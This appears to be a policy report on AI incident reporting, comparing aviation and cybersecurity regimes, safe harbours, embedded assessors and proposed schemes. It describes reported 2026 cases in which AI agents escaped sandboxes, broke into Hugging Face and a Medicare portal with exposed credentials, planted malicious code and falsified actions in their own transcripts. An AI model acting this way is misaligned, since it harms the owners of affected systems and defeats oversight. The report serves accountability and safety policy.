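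Kara also proposes piloting safe harbours, which would limit penalties for what companies report early and candidly. California used OpenAI's disclosures in its lawsuit, which gives companies a reason to want this protection. The final recommendation is that developers plan how to fix each failure, that someone checks whether they have done it, and that the lessons are shared across the industry. Several of Irregular's customers had the same problem with test environments for months before any of them knew about the others.

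The most obvious objection to mandatory reporting is cost. OpenAI's search of its old records costs more than half a million dollars a day, which a smaller developer couldn't afford. But most of that money goes on finding incidents, and a report like California's takes little effort once a company has the facts. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller report after the company has dealt with the incident, so that paperwork doesn't slow the response. Cost is a stronger objection to Kara's other proposals, because independent investigations and storing the transcripts of millions of runs are both expensive.

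Reports of near misses could also overwhelm the authorities. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of runs. If every attempt needed its own report, a state office would receive thousands of nearly identical forms and might overlook the important ones. It would make more sense for companies to report totals for routine attempts at regular intervals, and to file individual reports when an agent gains control of a system or gets onto the internet against its instructions. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators change which events must be reported over time, because some kinds of event become less informative once people understand them.

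A law that covers near misses also needs a workable definition of them. Companies will interpret a "reasonably foreseeable" risk differently, and cautious lawyers may report everything or argue that nothing qualifies. SB 53's present threshold is not much clearer. Arnold and Llerena want a regulator with the power to write detailed rules, which would help. Lawmakers could also require a report whenever an agent enters someone else's system without the owner's permission. This rule would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents without any debate about deception or catastrophe. It would miss the police tip, and people would still argue about whether it covers public wikis, but a company could usually apply it within a day or two of finding the transcript.

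These reporting rules don't help if the company never looks for the transcript. SB 53's 15-day deadline and the proposed 48-hour deadline both start at discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring finds fewer incidents it has to report. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar incentive to skip or weaken risk assessments when the law sets no minimum standard for them. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring during training and evaluation would partly fix this problem if the law also specified how good the monitoring had to be.

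## What can be learned from incident reporting in aviation and cybersecurity?

Reporting rules also depend on people honestly describing what went wrong. US aviation authorities faced this problem in the 1970s and ended up with two separate channels, one for confidential reports of near misses and one for independent accident investigations. Cybersecurity has a looser collection of tools, several of which have recently lost funding, legal backing or staff.

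### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped the same crash. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no authority over pilots, began running it instead. The FAA still pays for the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

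A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it, alert the authorities if the hazard is urgent, and sometimes call the reporter with questions. They then cut off the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamp it with the date and mail it back without keeping a copy. They add the rest of the report to a public database, without details that could identify the reporter.

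The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for people who can use the returned slip to show that they reported the violation within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or evidence of incompetence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. When the waiver applies, the FAA can still record the violation.

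The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA warns users not to infer from them how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. So although AI researchers cite this system most often as a model for incident reporting, it provides early warnings and detailed explanations, not the kind of comparable incident rates that are missing for AI agents.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from individuals, and the closest AI equivalent would take them from engineers, contractors and evaluators as well as companies. OpenAI's responders saw agents misusing the package service on 27 June, but the information didn't reach the leaders who needed it. A confidential outside channel would have given those responders another place to report it.

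Hiding who sent a report would be harder in AI than in aviation. A pilot is one of hundreds of thousands, but a report about an unreleased model attacking a well-known AI platform could come from only a few companies, and perhaps only a few people on call that night. Removing names would do little to protect the people who report, so an AI scheme would have to rely more on legal limits on how anyone could use the reports.

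A shared catalogue would also need a body to collect reports without regulating the companies that submit them, as NASA does for aviation. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) proposes NIST, which works with companies on standards but doesn't regulate them. That proposal is harder to defend now than in 2024, because the White House task force's demands for immediate disclosure may make companies doubt that NIST would keep a candid report to itself.

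### Independent accident investigation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, sets international rules for investigating air accidents. The sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and courts must deal with blame separately. Each country needs an investigating authority independent of its aviation regulator. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can send representatives. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible, though many countries publish late or never.

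In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. It can issue subpoenas but cannot regulate or fine anyone. It publishes a probable cause and recommendations. Manufacturers and airlines contribute technical staff as "parties" to an investigation, but the NTSB sets the terms and doesn't admit their lawyers or insurers. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to an investigation's material after the company gave journalists non-public information about a door panel that had blown off one of its aircraft. President Trump's removal of the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 raised doubts about its independence.

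US law bars anyone suing for damages from using the NTSB's final report as evidence, but allows them to use its investigators' factual reports. The same distinction between analysis and facts would suit AI incidents well. A company could safely speculate about why a model misbehaved, and revise its view as Anthropic did between July and September, while the affected organisation could still prove which data the agent took.

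No body has powers over AI companies comparable to those of air accident investigators. Under rules like Annex 13, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare portal incident and the US would have sent a representative. Australia has its own forensic investigation, but that investigation depends heavily on OpenAI's cooperation because OpenAI holds the transcripts.

Air crash investigators also take charge of the wreckage and can usually examine another aircraft of the same type. The models involved in several of the 2026 cases were never released, and METR could not query the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Investigators of AI incidents would need the power to make a company preserve a model and run it under supervision. Otherwise, they would have only the transcripts. It is sensible to stop using a dangerous model,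 but the company can still keep it available to investigators.

### Names and scores for software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), which the non-profit MITRE has run since 1999, gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228, so vendors, customers and researchers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Hundreds of organisations, many of them software makers, issue identifiers for flaws in their own products. Croxton and colleagues point out that the list contains no analysis. NIST adds some in a separate database.

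The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed list of questions about the flaw, including whether an attacker needs a password and how much data the flaw would expose. The answers appear next to the score in a short code, so anyone who disagrees with the score can see which answer they dispute.

These systems are in use but fragile. The government contract for CVE came within a day of expiring in April 2025, before CISA extended it for 11 months. NIST fell badly behind with its analysis in 2024, when the list grew by about 40,000 flaws.

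Common identifiers would carry over to AI agents fairly well if the catalogue distinguished flaws from incidents. A CVE number refers to a flaw, which might lead to thousands of break-ins or none. In Irregular's exercise, the matching company name would get one number as a flaw, and each intrusion that followed would get its own. This would settle much of the argument over whether the developers' cases were "materially separate". A confidential identifier for each affected organisation could also show whether several developers' models had entered the same company, without naming it publicly.

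Jack Nelson, security chief of the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that CVE disclosures were an imperfect but decent reference point. He expected AI agent incidents to be hard to standardise because they cover a broad area.

Scores are a bigger problem, because a software flaw behaves in much the same way for anyone who tests the same version, whereas Anthropic's research model usually behaved differently in replays than it had in the incident. A single behaviour score would suggest more certainty than anyone has. CVSS also shows the answers behind each score, and that practice is more useful to copy than its scale.

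### Sharing centres, legal cover and the review board

Since the late 1990s, banks, power companies and other industries have run information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where members privately warn one another about attacks. An ISAC for US state and local governments lost its federal funding in September 2025 and now charges for membership. In an early collection of ideas on AI incident reporting, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues suggested creating a similar centre for AI or adding an AI branch to the existing one for information technology.

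AI developers already have a similar arrangement for sharing information. In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to exchange information through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement covers flaws in models, threats against them, and dangerous capabilities such as hacking and autonomous action.

All four developers with cases in 2026 belonged to the Forum, but they took months to discover that they had a common problem with Irregular. Members can't use a sharing agreement to report a problem that none of them has noticed. It is also unclear whether a badly isolated test environment, or a training exercise that rewards shortcuts, falls into any of the agreement's three categories.

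The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of a cyberattack. It also lets competitors cooperate without breaking antitrust law and restricts how regulators use the shared information. The act would more readily cover the addresses and methods an agent used than an account of how its developer trained it. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, and six weeks later Congress revived it for only 11 weeks. Such short extensions make it hard for companies to plan years of openness, because the protection may expire after they write a report.

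Cybersecurity's closest equivalent to the NTSB was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up in 2022 with members from government and industry. It could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate, and some of its members worked for companies with a stake in its findings. It still produced a severe report in 2024, concluding that an intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable. DHS dismissed all the members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.

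An AI incident review board would need a firmer legal basis than the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose work the Department of Homeland Security could end with a memo. A statute establishes the National Transportation Safety Board and gives it its powers.

### Where the comparison fails

Aviation can compare accident rates because airlines count flights and flight hours. AI has no agreed measure of exposure. Hours of agent activity would be a better measure than the number of runs, because a run may last a minute or more than a day. But an hour in a sealed sandbox carries far less risk than an hour on the open internet, so developers would have to record how long agents could reach outside systems. In several of the 2026 cases, developers didn't know that their agents could reach them.

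AI also has few leading developers, and they compete closely. Airlines compete too, but they fly the same types of aircraft, and a crash at one frightens passengers at all of them. A detailed account of a training mistake may reveal to a rival how a company trains its models. Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote a 2020 paper by Brundage and others, which argues that the organisation that shares an incident bears most of the burden, while everyone benefits. The 2020 paper proposes that a neutral party collect the reports under non-disclosure agreements and remove the names, but with so few companies, rivals could often guess whose reports they were.

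A report of how an agent got out of a sandbox could help criminals, or anyone trying to make another agent do the same, whereas a report of a confusing landing approach can't help anyone attack an airport. Cybersecurity researchers handle this risk by telling the vendor first and publishing once a fix is available. This works for the ordinary software flaws that agents exploit, such as the Artifactory flaw, which OpenAI reported to Artifactory's vendor. It works less well when the weakness is a model's tendency to reason its way past a limit, because nobody can fix that tendency by a set date.

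This is a reason to delay or redact some details, but it doesn't justify much of the silence in 2026. Many of the agents got in with weak or exposed passwords, and attackers would learn nothing from reading about that. Anthropic published the transcript of Mythos 5's malicious package with only light redactions.

### Why companies keep quiet

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies and governments would build their own collections and connect them. Eight years later, this has mostly not happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames the law more than indifference. A plaintiff has to show that harm occurred to win damages, and a catalogue of AI incidents records harms. If someone sues, the company may have to hand over its catalogue during discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. Engineers who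 explain a failure more honestly therefore give the plaintiff more useful evidence.

McGregor thinks this risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Companies still collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

Collecting reports of security flaws is politically easy for governments, because companies and the public both benefit, but powerful companies resist the collection of evidence that could make them liable. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents. That would cover the 2026 intrusions but not the false police tip.

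McGregor advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This would stop a company from repeating its own mistakes, but it wouldn't help anyone else. The company would be in the same position as United in 1974, which had warned only its own pilots.

Hoefer describes the same difficulty from the reader's side, noting that a good report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when, which a prosecutor, regulator or plaintiff would also want to establish. Legal caution may be one reason OpenAI has not explained why its staff decided on 27 June to let the evaluation continue.

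The Frontier Model Forum made a similar case in a brief of 12 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach. It argues that sharing depends on trust, which disappears quickly if companies expect penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It wants governments to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, so that telling a rival about a problem doesn't create a duty to tell a regulator. It would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, partly so that regulators don't receive too many reports.

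The Forum's members would have to file those reports, so they probably prefer the voluntary channel. The warning about trust is still plausible, as the FAA's first attempt at a reporting programme suggests. But Hugging Face and the Australian government would have learned nothing from voluntary sharing among six developers. Aviation also has separate voluntary and mandatory channels, and airlines must report accidents to the NTSB regardless of how much they trust it.

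Fear of lawsuits only partly explains the events of 2026. Anthropic published its first three incidents within six days of finding them, while Meta and Google said much less. All four companies face the same courts, so a company's culture and the public attention it receives must also affect how much it discloses.

### What a safe harbour would forgive

Shrishak's 2023 proposal for a safe harbour, quoted by Stein-Perlman and colleagues, adapts the ASRS rules to near misses involving AI. Reports would be voluntary, confidential and simple to file, and each reporter would get proof of submission, which they could use to seek limited immunity from fines. A trusted third party would keep the database so that the regulator never received reporters' names.

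The main objection is that this could protect negligent companies. A company might skimp on isolating its agents, report each escape and avoid the fine every time. The organisations whose systems the agents entered would suffer the harm without having agreed to the arrangement.

Aviation's rules, especially those for companies, answer much of this objection. An airline can avoid an FAA fine for an inadvertent violation if it discloses the violation as soon as it finds it, before the FAA learns of it some other way. The airline must also stop the violation immediately and carry out a lasting fix that satisfies the FAA.

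If those conditions applied to the 2026 incidents, Anthropic would have a reasonable claim for its July incidents, at least on speed. OpenAI would probably have no claim for the Medicare portal, because it waited 30 days after finding the intrusion. Its claim for the Hugging Face breach would also be weak, because Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

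The misuse of Artifactory in June is a harder case. If OpenAI had promptly reported it as a near miss, there would be a good argument for forgiving the original lapse. The argument for forgiving the decision to let the run continue would be much weaker, because by then staff understood what the agents were doing and the risk was no longer inadvertent.

A safe harbour of this kind limits what a regulator can do. It should leave affected organisations free to sue for their losses, because a company that destroys people's data should have to pay for the damage even if it explains the cause well. It also need not hide the facts from those organisations. Companies would then still have some reason to fear legal discovery, but an NTSB-style rule that protects only the analysis would reduce that fear.

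### Who checks the reports?

ASRS can accept pilots' reports without checking every detail because it uses them to find hazards, not to judge anyone. If a company gets a lighter penalty for disclosing an incident, its report needs closer checking because the company could leave out the worst part.

The nearest example so far is METR's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and then let them return twice. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, later wrote that the AI agents they used for analysis often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident. The investigators still corrected OpenAI's account of the motive of the agents in the breach, which is a good reason to commission such work, but they had to stay within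 a scope that OpenAI had agreed to.

Outside evaluators usually test finished models, and giving them longer access might help. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. By then, Anthropic had promised to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September.

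### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with its four outside evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ a good deal between agreements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and access | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI can withhold information and must approve the employees it talks to |
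| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what monitors missed; later, the monitors | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access", without public details | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

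Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its conditions most fully. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and approves the staff who take part. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, and Transluce can complain to it directly. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

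The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seriously limits what outsiders can learn about incidents, since such a model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar tendency in another internal-only model, the committee would learn about it but the public would not.

Apollo negotiated other safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm it.

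That rule makes some sense for technical claims, since employees can be mistaken. It would work badly in an incident inquiry, where the most important evidence may be one engineer's memory of warning a manager. The NTSB decides for itself which witnesses to believe.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the related complaint that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Messages between staff would probably be the best evidence of what happened to the warnings in May and June.

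Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's work looks more like consultancy. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's findings may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count them as an independent check on what OpenAI reports.

By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public about the terms of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Nightingale predicted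 in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

An air accident investigator doesn't have to negotiate such terms with the manufacturer, but the four assessors have no legal power to demand anything, and OpenAI had no legal obligation to let them in. Their strongest protection is the right to report publicly what OpenAI refused them. Transluce's six weeks will end in January, so its report may be the first test of that right.

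## Which shared reporting schemes exist or have been proposed?

A shared scheme would have to collect records from many companies on the same terms, whereas each of OpenAI's four assessors examines one company on terms that company agreed to. Operators of public databases have tried for years to collect such records from outside the companies. Since August 2026, an industry alliance, three US agencies and the prime minister of Singapore have each made a new proposal.

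### Catalogues built from the news

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a news article or other public document. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. They grouped 12 reports of the attack on Hugging Face into one incident, for example. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), a volunteer project, works in a similar way but also includes public disputes about AI systems. The OECD's monitor relies mostly on software to gather news articles, group those that seem to be about the same event, and write the summary and classification.

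None of the three can make a company hand over its records. The databases depend on press reports, which are public, easy to collect and possible to check, so they miss any incident that nobody has written about. India's cyber agency named neither the AI providers nor the affected organisations in its October advisory, so a database could make little more than one vague entry from it, however many intrusions there were. Entries also go out of date. A record based on July's articles about Anthropic would omit the deleted user account that the company disclosed in September, unless someone updated the record.

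The OECD monitor has at least two entries on the summer's events. One, whose headline mentions the "congressional scrutiny" that followed, combines the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The other, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, covers OpenAI alone and mentions Hugging Face and Modal, the cloud company where agents took over a customer's application. The Hugging Face breach therefore appears in both entries, while Anthropic's separate incidents share the first with OpenAI's. The monitor classifies both entries as hazards, so a count of them would include no incidents.

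The likely reason is that the software sorts articles, and one article often covers several incidents, especially when Congress takes an interest. The second entry also has factual problems. Its summary describes breaches at two companies but adds that "no agents left OpenAI's network", which is true only in the sense that the models kept running on OpenAI's computers. The explanation below it gives the absence of harm as the reason for calling the event a hazard. The OECD warns on both pages that the text does not represent its official views, but people who download the data for statistics may not see it.

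*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a 2024 paper from the think tank CSET, reviews the existing databases and government schemes and proposes combining several kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency, and individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, all in a standard format. The news-based catalogues would remain useful as a check on what companies had left out.

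MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) introduces a newer tool, FLARE-AI, a public website where anyone who notices a flaw or incident in a general-purpose AI system can report it. People often report a flaw that affects many companies to only one of them, and Irregular's customers were in a similar position. FLARE-AI is meant to send one report to everyone who needs it. A bystander like the one who spotted the malicious code in AISI's test could also use it. FLARE-AI is still a demonstration and delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them.

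### SAFE: an industry exchange

The most detailed new proposal came from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia announced in July, days after the Hugging Face disclosure. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, now runs the alliance. On 4 August the foundation published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, and invited comments on GitHub. According to the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the first version was written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members, including Hugging Face, whose servers agents had broken into three weeks earlier.

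Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a draft scheme open to AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could join only as "non-controlling observers". That would put AISI in an awkward position, since it is a government body that has had an incident of its own.

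Members would have to report when an AI system

- accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information; or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

They would also report certain near misses. The belief that an environment was simulated complicated many of the 2026 accounts, but under the draft that belief "does not remove the duty to report it". Anthropic's July incidents would count, as would Google's and Meta's, and nobody would have to settle what the models believed or whether they were misaligned. The false tip to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't count, because the model entered no system and took no confidential information. The case of AISI's agent looks more like a near miss, because a maintainer rejected its malicious code.

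Under the draft, members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would have 72 hours to notify customers of a "credible" exposure of data. They would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, and give an update on repairs within 90 days.

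If those periods run from discovery, Anthropic's confidential report on its first three incidents would have been due on 30 July. Anthropic identified the incidents on Friday 24 July and published its findings on the 30th. OpenAI found the intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal on 11 August, so its report to SAFE would have been due on 17 August and its public report on 10 September, the day it first emailed Services Australia. If Irregular told Google in late July, when it told the other developers, Google's public report would have been due by the end of August. Google confirmed the case on 18 September.

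The near-miss rule might have mattered more than any of these. OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing the company's package service on Saturday 27 June. If that counted as a near miss, a report would have been due on 2 July, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face. SAFE's analysts would have been unlikely to predict the target, but they could have asked why the agents were still running.

*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part of the scheme. He argues that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, but other organisations with similar systems need to know about it. He also thinks the usual channels for reporting software flaws don't suit these incidents, because there may be no patch to issue and no specific flaw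 to assign an identifier to. That is true of a model's tendencies, but less so of the weak passwords and open connections behind many of the 2026 cases.

### What SAFE members would keep, and who would see it

Members would preserve the agent's prompts, its transcript and tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the harness (the software that runs an agent) to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it captures everything the agent does. The comparison is limited because some of OpenAI's agents falsified actions in their own transcripts, which an aircraft can't do to its flight recorder, so investigators would also want the affected organisation's logs.

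SAFE would analyse the confidential reports for recurring failures and turn them into recommendations, tests and detection rules that anyone could use. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings. This will need some care because several of the companies that drafted the scheme sell security products and would benefit commercially from learning early how a leading developer's safeguards failed. Before sending a report, an AI developer would reasonably want to know who could read it.

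A company would also want to know who could use its report in court. The alliance modelled its scheme on NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, but without the limits on penalties that persuade pilots to report. TinyFish's newsletter item *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyers could demand the records that members keep for SAFE. The draft calls for much more evidence from companies than the public databases do, but gives them no new protection for it.

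Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy security chief, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But the companies with the most to report had not joined the Open Secure AI Alliance. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) noted in August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not members, and in October Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) found that the alliance's member list still included none of the three, nor Meta. Microsoft is a member, and NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* announced that Amazon had joined on the day the draft guidelines were released.

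When Tech.eu asked why OpenAI was missing from the alliance, Mark Weatherford, who heads cybersecurity policy at Nvidia, replied that several big companies had not signed up and that the Linux Foundation was vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of applicants. He did not say whether OpenAI had applied. He also said that Nvidia wanted to get ahead of the debate in Washington about regulating open and closed models. The alliance grew out of an open letter asking the White House to support open-source AI. OpenAI and Google signed that letter, but a developer may still stay away because of the alliance's politics and not because it objects to reporting incidents.

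SAFE does not seem to have started. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. By early December, the alliance had apparently not announced a final text or a working channel for reports.

### What the US agencies ask for

Developers can already follow the voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during AI tests. The last three of its ten practices cover reporting.

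Practice 8 covers coordination with affected parties. Under practice 9, as The Vanguard USA describes it, organisations should meet their legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and voluntarily tell the AI centres at NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. Practice 10 is to share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". Developers can decide what that means, so Google might well argue that September was as early as feasible. By contrast, a Senate bill would give the Pentagon's big AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents.

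Some of the earlier practices would improve the reports. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that developers set up a channel for affected outsiders to contact them. Hugging Face could have used one in July if it had known whose agents were attacking it. The Medicare case, in which OpenAI sent its first notice to a public mailbox, suggests that contact from developers to affected outsiders needs attention too. The agencies also want developers to preserve a model's weights and test environment for as long as investigators need them. Investigators could then question the model, which METR could not do at OpenAI.

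The Mitiga co-founder who criticised the guidance in TechRadar also objects to where it looks for evidence. The practices call for monitoring the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, but leave out the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. The system's owner records how those are used, and the agent doesn't write that record. This is a good point, given how many agents in 2026 entered systems with somebody else's credentials. Affected organisations would still have to keep their logs until someone told them to look.

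NIST's longer-term plans are in its Internal Report 8621, which summarises a workshop with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk reports that NIST intends to update its main guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It will also examine what logs AI systems should keep and what AI-specific needs exist for sharing and reporting information, and set up a community of interest where organisations can compare experiences. One of the planned documents, a set of voluntary principles for agents that stray outside their tasks in training and evaluation, closely matches the October practices. The road map has no deadlines for the rest.

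Workshop participants identified a conflict that any shared scheme will face. Investigators want prompts, outputs and records of tool use, but this material may contain private data, including data an agent took from the affected organisation. The second part of the guide could also be narrow. In its workshop slides, NIST described the scope as incidents involving harm, "particularly to national security and public safety", so the theft of a small company's customer list may not be a high priority.

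### Sharing among the developers

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including all four developers with incidents in 2026, already exchange three kinds of safety information under a voluntary, deliberately narrow agreement. They may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their monitoring, evaluations or incident response plans. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements for the agreement to protect intellectual property and keep the companies compliant with antitrust law.

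These arrangements have an advantage over SAFE because a company that shares a problem knows who will receive the information and how they may use it. The Forum reported in May that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members. It gave no examples or numbers, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

No public information shows that any of the 2026 incidents were shared through the Forum. Only one warning is known to have passed from one developer's case to another's, and it went through their shared supplier, Irregular. The companies may have discussed the incidents privately, and the agreement doesn't require them to disclose that.

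The Forum wants to bring in other developers and is exploring what it could share with governments. It has not proposed including organisations whose systems agents have entered. Its brief treats notifying them as part of incident response, not information sharing.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a Hindi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026) that cites The Information. The companies hope it will be running by late 2026 or early 2027. Its main job would be to turn their public safety promises into practical standards. The report does not mention collecting incidents, but a promise to disclose them would be an obvious thing to standardise.

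### Singapore's pilot

On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries try out incident reporting on a small scale rather than start with "an elaborate new international architecture". He was speaking at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, which Finland and Norway had called to follow up a September declaration on controlling frontier AI. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that participants would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, and then work out how to collect and exchange it securely.

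It makes sense to agree on categories before setting up a secure channel, because the companies' figures would not be comparable if each company counted something different. Agreeing on categories also takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to reveal anything.

Wong also suggested collecting reports from users. He said that most of what governments know about the safety of these models comes from the developers, although governments and businesses also use the models and encounter failures. In CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, he adds that there may be lessons in such cases even when no law requires a report, and that sharing should respect legitimate security and commercial concerns. Users could report failures of released products that a developer never sees. Their reports would help much less with agents in training,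 which caused most of the incidents of 2026. For those, the participating countries would need reports from the developers or from affected organisations within their own borders.

Participation would be voluntary, and no pilot seems to have started yet.

### The schemes compared

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines an incident broadly as an event that caused or could have caused harm, and treats reporting systems as a matter of institutional design. The table compares some of the design choices in each scheme. The entries for SAFE and the Singapore pilot describe proposals.

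| Scheme | Who takes part | What triggers a record | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit | A public report of harm or near harm | None | Its editors | The entry | None |
| OECD monitor | No members | News of an incident or hazard | None | OECD software | The entry | None |
| SAFE | Organisations that join | Unauthorised access, breach of confidential data, continued probing, some near misses | Four business days; 30 days for the public report | SAFE and affected organisations | Preliminary reports and general lessons | No penalties announced |
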